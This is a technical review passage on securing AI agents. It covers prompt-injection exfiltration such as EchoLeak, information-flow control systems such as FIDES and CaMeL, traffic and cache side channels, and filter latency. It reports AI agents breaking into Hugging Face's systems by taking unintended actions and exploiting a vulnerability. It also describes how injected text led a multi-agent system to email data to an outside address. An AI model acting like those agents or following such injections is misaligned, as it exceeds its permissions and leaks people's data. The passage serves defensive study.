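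Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. An operator could, for example, switch off outside web access for the rest of a session once the model has opened a private file.

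### EchoLeak and the Hugging Face break-in

EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. An outsider could make Copilot send out private data by sending an employee one email, even if the employee clicked on nothing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, any data in Copilot's context was at risk. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 but reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

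*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the attack got past two of Microsoft's text-based defences, a classifier for planted instructions and the removal of links. The deeper problem was that text from an outsider entered the same context as private files, in a system that still had a way to send data out. Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft finalised a patch in May, and customers did not have to do anything.

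In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) write in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that the agents took unintended actions, communicated through shared channels and exploited a vulnerability to get in. Gregory and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that agents can do serious harm, and call for stronger controls on how agents share information and use tools.

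A filter applied only to each agent's final answer misses the messages that agents send one another, so an operator also has to control those channels.

### Labels that travel with the data

Switching off a channel for a whole session also blocks legitimate work, such as emailing a colleague a summary of a contract. Information-flow control instead attaches restrictions to the data and checks them when the assistant tries to act. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works for AI agents.

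1. Each piece of data gets a label that states who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source.
2. When the system combines data, it combines the labels. If $x$ has permitted readers $R_x$ and $y$ has permitted readers $R_y$, anything made from both has readers

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

and counts as trusted only if $x$ and $y$ are both trusted.

3. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. For a message containing $z$ to recipients $P$, the confidentiality rule is $P \subseteq R_z$, meaning that every recipient must be a permitted reader.

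Suppose Dana asks her assistant to compare a private budget file with a supplier's email and message her manager, Omar, about any differences.

| Data | Permitted readers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Budget file | Dana, Omar, Lee | Trusted |
| Supplier's email | Dana, Omar, supplier | Untrusted |
| Everything combined | Dana, Omar | Untrusted |

The company's policy allows a message if every recipient may read its contents, or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. The policy allows the assistant's message to Omar because he may read its contents. If text in the supplier's email had misled the model into writing to an outside address, the message would fail both conditions, and the software would block it without having to recognise anything suspicious in the email.

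Other actions can have stricter rules. A payment might require a trusted context, so the assistant could not pay the supplier after reading the email, even if the bill were genuine. Even with the labels, the supplier's text could still cause the model to tell Omar about a difference that does not exist.

If Dana had instead asked the assistant to send the budget to an outside auditor, and the assistant had read nothing untrusted, the policy would have allowed that too, because her instruction counts as a deliberate decision to share the file. A stricter company could also require the recipient to be listed as a reader of the file. The software would then refuse to send the budget until someone added the auditor.

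### How FIDES keeps untrusted text from the planner

In this example, a single email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, postpones this by hiding the email from the planner, the model that chooses the next action. FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to a tool, and FIDES fills in the contents when it makes the call. FIDES hides a result only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive.

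When a task requires a model to read the hidden text, FIDES sends the text to a quarantined model, which is separate from the planner and has no tools. If Dana wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed in her email, the planner can ask the quarantined model whether the email proposes one and accept only yes or no. That answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting details into a second variable, which the calendar tool uses without the planner seeing them. The policy has to make an exception for the yes-or-no answer because it came from untrusted text.

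Many small answers can still add up to a large disclosure. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapted FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen, warns that a planner could eventually learn everything about its environment by repeatedly querying the same hidden variable, so its version limits the number of calls.

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which covers data copied directly into an output but not information that an observer infers from the agent's choice of actions. If an assistant books a clinic appointment only when a private test result is positive, the booking reveals the result. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or packet sizes. Costa and colleagues say that preventing all these leaks would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read something confidential.

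The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, plus attacks hidden in data that tools return. The basic planner puts every tool result directly into the conversation. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly.

| GPT-4o planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
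|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack with either planner, and hiding text let FIDES complete about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with checks. But full protection reduced average task completion from 84% to 50%. According to the paper's introduction, hiding text reduces task completion by only 6.3% before policy checks are added, whereas the paper's GPT-4o results show a gap of 23.7 points. A stronger reasoning model, o1, used the variables better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

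The zeros partly reflect how the researchers assigned the labels. They labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, so no attack could arrive through a field labelled trusted. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will target and could easily mislabel one, for example by trusting a company calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders.

The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how an attack works.

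### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, another 2025 design, makes a plan before the agent reads any data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) outlines its three parts: a privileged model that turns the user's request into a plan, a quarantined model that processes untrusted text without access to tools, and an interpreter that tracks where each value came from and checks policies before each tool call.

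CaMeL's plan is a Python program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives CaMeL control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add a new action. Hostile text could still change the contents of a planned message, so confidentiality depends on the separate data policies.

CaMeL's measured usefulness varies widely. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) lists earlier AgentDojo results for two models. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies enabled. All three papers present systems that compete with CaMeL.

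| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results, o4-mini | 62.5–81.4%, depending on setting | 1 of 963 |
| Earlier results, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4–53.8%, depending on setting | 0 of 963 |
| *SecureClaw*'s adapted run | 29.9% without an attack, 31.0% under attack | 0 of 629 |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking only, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% without an attack, 30% under attack | None |

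The security results agree closely, but the task results depend on the model, the adaptation and the policies. The earlier task figures were probably measured under attack, since they match whole numbers of attacked runs. For example, Gemini's 1.4% is 2 of the 140 runs on travel tasks. o4-mini reached 74.3% on the same tasks, so Gemini probably failed more because it had difficulty writing suitable programs than because of the security rules. In the banking test, CaMeL completed half as many tasks with the policies turned on.

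CaMeL also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task.

Several 2026 systems try to recover the lost tasks. Randori, the system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies enabled, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. *SecureClaw* lets the model choose each action after seeing the previous result. It completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 for the adapted CaMeL, but unlike CaMeL, it did not stop every attack. TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, did far better than CaMeL on travel tasks with Gemini, but worse in all four settings with o4-mini.

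Zhou and colleagues also let an agent plan again after seeing data. The agent writes each step in a programming language whose types encode the policy. An automatic checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks the policy. An agent can start helpers with stricter permissions than its own but never looser. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

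### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents: one searched a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker's text in the database did not change the first two agents' plans, because both treated it as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The third agent sent the summary to the colleague and emailed it to an outside address.

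The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses two channels between agents. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output. The other carries data with its labels, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the data's contents. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

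The experiments ran without data policies, so they tested control over the agents' actions but not the confidentiality rules. On a set of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average.

### How labels spread until nothing can move

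Labels only become stricter as an agent combines data, a problem called label creep. Suppose each document in a 100-person company is open to a random 80 employees. After reading ten documents, an assistant can send its output only to people who can read all ten, or about 11 employees ($100 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 10.7$). The restriction applies even to a lunch invitation that uses nothing from the documents, because the system cannot determine which parts of the model's input influenced its output.

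Gregory and colleagues simulated label creep in groups of agents, without running a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had been exposed to it, because they assumed a strict policy might block those calls. When 4 of a task's 20 calls introduced sensitive data, this share was about 5 percentage points higher if all messages went through a central coordinator than if agents communicated directly, because the coordinator picked up labels from every agent.

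Giving sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread of labels, as did dividing the work among more agents. But if every agent can contact every other, going from 5 agents to 20 increases the number of links to monitor from 10 to 190. Even the best arrangement could not prevent labels from spreading, since some tasks need the sensitive data.

More precise tracking also helps. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to a tool call and drops the labels of the rest. On one agent, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. A policy using the reduced labels blocked all 34 attack calls, but with so few calls, the true rate of attacks getting through could be as high as about 8%. Because the method only estimates what influenced the model, it no longer provides a guarantee.

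### Declassification and approval

The remaining option is to relax a label deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes declassification, which permits a specified release of sensitive data, from endorsement, which lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. A company might declassify the total of a salary file but keep the individual salaries restricted. Fixed rules like this work for releases the company can foresee, but the system has to ask a person about any others.

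Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to ask for the user's approval less often. PRUDENTIA tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to endorse a document once, such as an email listing ten tasks, instead of approving each tool call that follows. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES.

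Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier tests overstated the drawbacks of information-flow control. Those tests did not let the protected agent ask for approval, but compared it with an unprotected agent that could do anything, as if a person had approved every action. In practice, many agents already ask before they change a file or run a program, and labels can show which of those requests are unnecessary. Their measurements assume that users approve every request needed to finish a legitimate task, and do not show how often users would notice a bad one. A mistaken endorsement is also worse than a mistaken approval, because it lets the endorsed document influence every later action.

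Kolluri and colleagues left out blanket declassification of confidential data and kept approval for each action, because whether a release is appropriate usually depends on the situation. Frequent requests can lead people to approve without reading, and even a careful user may lack the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it, and cites work showing that an agent can carry out a different action from the one the user approved.

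Suppose an assistant copies a salary table into a project folder, and an hour later asks Dana for permission to give a supplier access to the folder. The request looks routine, but if the software has kept the table's label, it can show her which file in the folder the supplier is not allowed to read.

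## Leakage through response timing, packet sizes and shared caches

Encryption hides the words of a reply from anyone watching the network, but not the size or arrival time of each packet. An observer can sometimes work out the subject of a conversation from these alone. Text filters, access rules and compute limits don't prevent this, because the reply goes to the right person, contains only what it should and need not use extra compute.

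Three channels matter most for language models.

| Channel | What the observer needs | What the observer may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes that follow token lengths | A view of the encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi network has | The topic, and sometimes the wording |
| Tokens accepted at each step of speculative decoding | The same view of the traffic | Which of a known set of questions the user asked |
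| Faster replies from a shared cache | An account on the same service | Whether somebody recently sent a text with a particular beginning |

### Token lengths

Web traffic normally travels under TLS, an encryption standard that adds a roughly constant number of bytes $C$ to whatever it encrypts:

$$\text{encrypted size} = \text{original size} + C$$

If a service streams one token per packet, the packet sizes reveal the length of every token. The reply "Your test is positive." might consist of tokens with 4, 5, 3, 9 and 1 characters, counting the spaces. "Your scan is clear." would give 4, 5, 3, 6 and 1, so an observer could tell the two apart. But "Your test is negative." has the same lengths as the first reply, so the observer would have to guess between them from context.

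In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make such guesses by exploiting the predictable style of AI assistants. They judged 11 of the 16 services they examined vulnerable and three more possibly vulnerable. They got these results on 10,000 GPT-4 replies.

| Result | First sentence | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| Topic inferred | 54.5% | 38.0% |
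| Text closely reconstructed | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Text reconstructed exactly | 13.8% | 0.3% |

The attack reconstructed 29% of first sentences and inferred the topic of 55%. The paper's summary reports these figures for responses rather than first sentences, and later papers such as *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cite 27% and 53%. The test for a correct topic was lenient. It counted a reconstruction with "weight loss and inflammation" as a success when the original said that certain foods help with "mental focus and productivity". On captured traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the success rate for first sentences ranged from 17.7% to 53.0%. The lowest rate was for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

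### Whisper Leak

Grouping tokens hides their individual lengths, but the overall pattern of a reply can still reveal its subject. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested this at Microsoft on 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to every model 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They then tested whether classifiers could identify the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted data.

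The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% in this test. According to the paper's text, 17 models scored above 98%, though its results table shows 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Amazon's Nova Lite was the least exposed, at 71.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent nearly 18 tokens at a time and still scored 84.0%.

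Sensitive topics are much rarer in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or project that if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering, an observer could still find 5–20% of the target conversations on 17 models with 100% precision. The test looks too small to support that. The precision figures for the other models fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations, in which a single false alarm corresponds to 4.3 per 10,000. At 20% recall, one false alarm would have reduced the projected precision to

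$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 4.3} \approx 4\%$$

With no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 13 per 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or warn that these are extrapolations. But they found that more training data improved the attack, so an internet provider with years of traffic might do better.

Traffic patterns can reveal more than the topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six kinds of request was made with 76.7% accuracy. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on, with up to 90.7% accuracy. These figures are for an observer who has examples of every possible answer, and the 60,000 exchanges came from only 60 prompts, so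 accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a smaller model, or a search of stored text, propose the next several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. The main model keeps the proposals up to the first wrong one, so a single step can produce one token or many. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, put the usual speedup at two to five times.

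The number of accepted tokens depends on the text, because common phrases are easier to guess than unusual ones. If the server sends the tokens from each step in one packet, the packet sizes show this pattern. Wei and colleagues tested whether an observer could use packet sizes to tell which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

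| Speculative-decoding scheme | Accuracy, temperature 0.3 | Accuracy, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The EAGLE test used a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client. Arrival times alone identified the question at most 14.4% of the time, because network delays distorted them.

The observer in these tests had recordings of the same 50 questions that users asked. When users rephrased the questions, the observer's highest accuracy in identifying them was 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. A medical chatbot with a fixed menu of questions is therefore more exposed than a general assistant. Padding every token to the same length does not stop the leak, because a packet with four tokens is still larger than a packet with one. In a test of that defence, accuracy stayed above 50%.

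REST can also leak the store of past text from which it takes its proposals, because a user who can see which tokens arrive together can tell which phrases are in the store. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 sequences this way in three hours. Operators who use such a scheme should keep private documents out of the store.

### Shared prompt caches

Many prompts start with the same text, such as an application's system prompt. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV cache for that text and reuses it for later requests that start identically, which shortens the time to first token. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) found that, on one test server, the time to first token for cached prompts was 22% of that for new ones. If unrelated customers share the cache, one of them can send a prompt and infer from a fast reply that someone else recently sent the same opening text.

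In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. For each test, they timed responses to 250 prompts that might be in the cache and 250 random prompts that could not be. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache between unrelated customers. An attacker's average precision in recognising a cached prompt was mostly about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

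Gu, Li and colleagues could not turn cache timing differences into a practical way of reading other people's prompts. One wrong token spoils every later guess, and an attacker can't repeat a measurement, because the first attempt puts the guessed text into the cache. Accuracy also fell to chance when the matching text was short. They expect more risk from known templates in which only a name or a diagnosis varies. Researchers have since published attacks that recover such text piece by piece, and *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tests a defence against three of them.

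### A padding example

Padding adds meaningless bytes to each packet to hide the size of its contents. Here is the earlier reply with every token padded to 16 bytes.

| Token | Your | test | is | positive | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bytes, with spaces | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 22 |
| Padded bytes | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 80 |

The padding adds 58 bytes, and all five packets now look alike. The observer can still count them and time their arrival.

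Padding each packet to 16 bytes is not enough if a step of speculative decoding can produce many tokens. Wei and colleagues pad to 1,024 bytes, which leaves room for up to 128 tokens per step. The example then takes 5,120 bytes, or 233 times the original, close to the 230-fold increase they report. That ratio excludes the other data in each packet. If every packet also carried 200 bytes of formatting and addresses, padding would raise the total from 1,022 to 6,120 bytes, about six times as much.

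The example server, which generates 10,000 tokens a second, would send about 82 megabits a second if it put each token in its own packet padded to 1,024 bytes. A data centre can easily carry that, and the padding takes almost no accelerator time. A mobile user would receive about half a megabyte for a 500-token answer.

Random padding adds less data. With 0 to 48 extra bytes per packet, the example grows by 120 bytes on average, to 6.5 times its original size. But larger contents still tend to make larger packets, so some of the pattern remains.

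### What leaks after padding and grouping

Wei and colleagues tested padding and grouping against an observer who already had recordings of the 50 questions. For defences tested on two question sets, the table gives the accuracy for the original set or the lowest accuracy reported.

| Defence | LADE | BiLD | REST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 49.2% | 100% |
| Grouping the tokens from 20 steps | 9.2% | 11.2% | 52% |
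| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Near 2% | Near 2% | 27% |
| Fixed packets of 1,024 bytes | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Grouping adds no padding, but it makes the text appear in bursts. If a server takes 60 steps a second, sending every 20 steps updates the screen three times a second, which most readers would tolerate. At ten steps a second, they would wait two seconds between bursts.

Padding and grouping were much less effective against the topic classifiers in *Whisper Leak*. The figures below are for GPT-4o mini, which benefited less from grouping than most of the other models tested.

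| Defence | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Extra fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. They cut the score of packet-size attacks on one DeepSeek model from 87.8% to 70.8% but made no difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. McDonald and Bar Or think the leakage left after random padding is probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques, but they were assessing their own employer's service, and the attack could improve.

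Sending fixed-size packets at a fixed rate gives stronger protection but uses more bandwidth and adds more delay. A service could also send the reply only once it is complete, but at 60 tokens a second, the reader of a 500-token answer would wait more than eight seconds to see any text. The total response time would still leak some information. In one experiment that McDonald and Bar Or describe, it revealed the target language of a translation.

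### Which providers changed their systems

Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024 in response to work by Weiss and colleagues. After learning of Whisper Leak, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. The 28-model results predate these fixes, so they don't show how exposed the same services are now.

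At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after the caching audit. OpenAI stopped sharing a cache between customers of one of its embedding models, which convert text to numbers for searching. OpenAI and Anthropic already limited cache sharing for their chat models to a single organisation, as their documentation said.

A fix by the model's provider may not protect every application built on that model. The provider's padding covers only the connection to the application's server, which streams the reply to the user over a separate connection. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common arrangements and found full defences in only one. It reports recovering, on average, about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations despite the padding or grouping in use. It also says OpenAI padded only its web chatbot. McDonald and Bar Or, however,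 cite a change to OpenAI's software library for developers, so some of the *NetEcho* results may already be out of date.

### Separating caches

A separate cache for each user stops one user from detecting another's prompts. A cache for each organisation is more efficient, but an employee might still learn that a colleague had sent a particular confidential document. The operator can separate the caches either way by mixing a secret value for the user or organisation into the label under which each block of text is stored. Identical text then matches only if it comes from the same user or organisation.

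Gu, Li and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching, since unrelated users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Yan and Zhang measured a much larger slowdown than this would suggest on workloads where prompts did share beginnings. Separation raised the median time to first token for ordinary users by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters at moderate load. On smaller models, the delay grew several-fold as load increased.

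An operator can recover some of the caching benefit by sharing only public text. Addagada adds the secret value at the point where prompts start to differ, so everyone still shares the system prompt. This keeps an estimated 93% of the benefit, but the defence has run only in a simulation. It also fails if private text comes before that point. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) also proposes isolating only selected prompt beginnings. Some selective designs use a classifier to decide which text is sensitive, and anything the classifier misses stays exposed.

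Delays can hide cache hits without separating the caches. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) lists random delays and constant response times among the options, and warns that they slow the service for everyone. A short random delay may also leave hits faster than misses on average. A delay that makes every hit look like a miss removes the timing signal, and the provider still saves the computation, but customers lose the speed. Some services also tell customers how many of their input tokens came from the cache, so the provider would have to leave hits on other customers' text out of those figures.

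*Mirage* applies such delays only to text that appears to be under attack. An attacker has to try many different continuations of the same beginning, so the system counts new continuations for each sensitive beginning. Once the count passes a limit, the system delays replies to match the usual time for text outside the cache. It delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the rest in a burst that an attacker could recognize. The count includes guesses from all accounts, so spreading them over thousands of accounts should not help.

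In Yan and Zhang's own tests on three models, *Mirage* made three attacks little better than guessing and handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches. The first few guesses still receive full-speed replies. An attacker can also deliberately push the count over the limit, which slows replies for legitimate users of that text to about the speed they would get with separate caches.

### The cost in capacity

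Padding and grouping use bandwidth, while separate caches use accelerator memory and computing time, the resources a service under attack needs most. Suppose 100 users of an assistant share a 2,000-token system prompt. On the 80-layer model described earlier, one copy of the prompt's KV cache takes up 656 megabytes. A separate copy for each user would take up 65.6 gigabytes, most of a large GPU's memory, and leave little room for active requests.

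Without a shared cache, the server also does more work for each new user. If a user's first request adds 200 tokens to a 2,000-token system prompt, the server has to process 2,200 tokens instead of 200. An attacker who opens 1,000 accounts and sends one request from each would cause 2.2 million tokens of prefill instead of 200,000. Sharing the cache entry for the system prompt avoids both problems, provided that the prompt contains nothing private.

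Turning off speculative decoding can be just as damaging. If speculation doubles the example server's speed to 10,000 tokens a second, turning it off would cut that to 5,000. Fifteen ordinary requests a second need 7,500, so the server would fall behind even without an attack. Speculation may help less on a busy server, but grouping and padding are still better because they hide much of the pattern and let the server keep its speed.

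Operators should plan capacity with the caches already separated. Otherwise they might merge the caches again when the service is overloaded, and an attacker could then bring the timing leak back by flooding the service.

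## The delay and computing cost of filtering

A filter uses computing power and can make users wait. How long they wait depends largely on where the operator puts the filter. A slow filter may add no delay if it runs while the model is busy, though it still uses a processor.

### How position determines delay

A full answer of $n$ tokens takes about $F + n/v$, where $F$ is the normal time to first token and $v$ is the generation speed. One check takes time $g$.

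An input check that runs before the model delays every request by $g$, but the server does no work on requests that the check blocks.

An input check can also start at the same moment as prefill, with the application holding the first token until the verdict arrives. The added delay is then

$$\max(0,\; g - F)$$

A check that runs in parallel with the model adds no delay if it finishes before the first token. But by then the server has done some or all of the prefill for requests it will refuse, so this protects capacity less well during an attack than running the check first. The application also has to hold back tool calls until the check returns a result, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

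A check on the finished answer delays the end of the answer only by $g$, but the user sees nothing until then, so the first text arrives later by $n/v + g$. A check on a stream holds back the newest $h$ tokens and delays the first text by

$$\frac{h}{v} + g$$

After that, text arrives at the normal speed as long as the check keeps up.

The table shows the results of these formulas for a 500-token answer generated at 80 tokens a second, where $F$ is 0.4 seconds, each check takes 0.1 seconds and 40 tokens are held back.

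| Arrangement | First text (seconds) | Complete answer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.40 | 6.65 |
| Input check before the model | 0.50 | 6.75 |
| Input check alongside the model | 0.40 | 6.65 |
| Check on the finished answer | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Check on a stream | 1.00 | 6.75 |

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) measured the delay and hardware use of running a guard model alongside a language model that works on encrypted text. The guard finished before the 200-token answer did, so it added no delay, but it occupied a second GPU and about 140 gibibytes of memory. When the guard instead shared a batch with the main model, it needed no extra memory, but a batch with room for sixteen requests could hold only eight because their checks took the other slots.

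### Parallel detectors in OneShield

An operator who runs several detectors can start them all at once. For detectors that take $g_1, \dots, g_k$,

$$\text{delay} = \max(g_1,\dots,g_k), \qquad \text{work} = g_1 + \dots + g_k$$

Three detectors that take 5, 20 and 80 milliseconds add 105 milliseconds of delay if they run in sequence and 80 if they run in parallel. They use 105 milliseconds of processor time either way. When they run in parallel, speeding up the first two would save processor time but wouldn't shorten the delay.

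*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that runs several detectors on the same text. Classifiers label text as, for example, abusive, extractors find personal data, and comparison detectors look for matches with proprietary documents. A coordinating service sends the text to all of them, waits for the last one to finish, and passes the findings to a policy manager, which releases, masks or blocks the text. Because the policy manager has all the findings, a rule can allow a person's name and mildly offensive language separately but block them together. However, even if one detector finds a clear violation immediately, the system can't act on it until the slowest detector finishes.

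The slowest detector, which looks for personal data, took an average of 0.521 milliseconds on prompts of up to 150 tokens. The time grew in proportion to length, so a 1,500-token prompt should take about 5 milliseconds. These figures are surprisingly low, because in the earlier comparison of redaction designs, the fastest one with a named-entity model took 13 milliseconds on text of similar length. OneShield's other detectors, which are supposedly even faster, include BERT classifiers and searches of document collections. Operators should measure the delay on their own hardware before relying on these figures.

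OneShield typically runs five instances of each detector, and each instance of a model-based detector keeps its own copy of the model in memory, so ten such detectors would need 50 copies. Model-based detectors can run on ordinary processors but are much faster on GPUs. IBM's internal deployment handled thousands of requests a day, or a few a minute on average, so it provides little evidence about delays under heavy load.

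### How much text to hold back

Holding back 40 tokens delays the first text by half a second at 80 tokens a second, and by two seconds at 20 tokens a second.

The held-back text gives the detector time to recognise a secret before any of it leaves. If the detector needs to see $r$ tokens of a secret, the number of tokens already sent by then is

$$\max(0,\; r - h)$$

Suppose a private encryption key takes up 100 tokens and the detector recognises it only when it is complete. If the filter holds back 40 tokens, it will already have released the first 60 by then. If the detector can instead recognise the key from a standard opening line after ten tokens, the filter can withhold the whole key. The operator should therefore choose $h$ according to how much text the detectors need, which may be far more than the length of a typical secret.

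The context that makes a detail sensitive can also come too late. An assistant might name an employee and say two sentences later that she is on medical leave. By then her name is on the screen, and the filter can only withhold the sentence about her leave.

### Checking one sentence at a time

A buffer can also hold text until the end of each sentence, so the detector can judge a complete statement. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes Guard, a filter built for a family of Polish language models. All requests and answers pass through Guard, which has two modes.

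In the first mode, Guard waits for the complete answer and runs all its checks. If a check fails, Guard can have the model revise the answer, then check and deliver the new version. A full rewrite roughly doubles the generation time. In the example above, a user would wait about 13 seconds before seeing anything.

In streaming mode, Guard collects tokens until a sentence ends, then checks it and forwards it. It can't correct text it has already sent, so at the first violation it stops the stream and sends a refusal message. To replace the earlier text, the user's own software would have to delete it.

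Guard also uses Presidio to replace names, addresses and similar details with placeholders. On a test of 1,600 allowed and forbidden items, the whole system was 94% accurate and had 92% recall on adversarial prompts. The test covered harmful content, so it didn't measure how much personal data the system would miss. Sentence buffers need a maximum length, since a long table or block of code may contain no full stop.

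Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, measured how much delay sentence checks add. Their guard model reads the question and everything written so far, so it can use context from earlier sentences. It checks each sentence while the main model writes the next one. If an answer has $N$ pieces of $s$ tokens each, the delay to the complete answer is about

$$g + (N-1)\,\max\!\left(0,\; g - \frac{s}{v}\right)$$

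The average answer in the researchers' tests had 16 pieces of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At up to 160 tokens a second, the model needs at least 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so every check except the last finishes before the model finishes the next piece. The added delay is 36 milliseconds, the same as for one check on the finished answer. Pausing the model for each check would add $16 \times 36 = 576$ milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the checks fall slightly behind, and the formula gives a delay of 107 milliseconds, close to the 102.5 that Yu and colleagues report.

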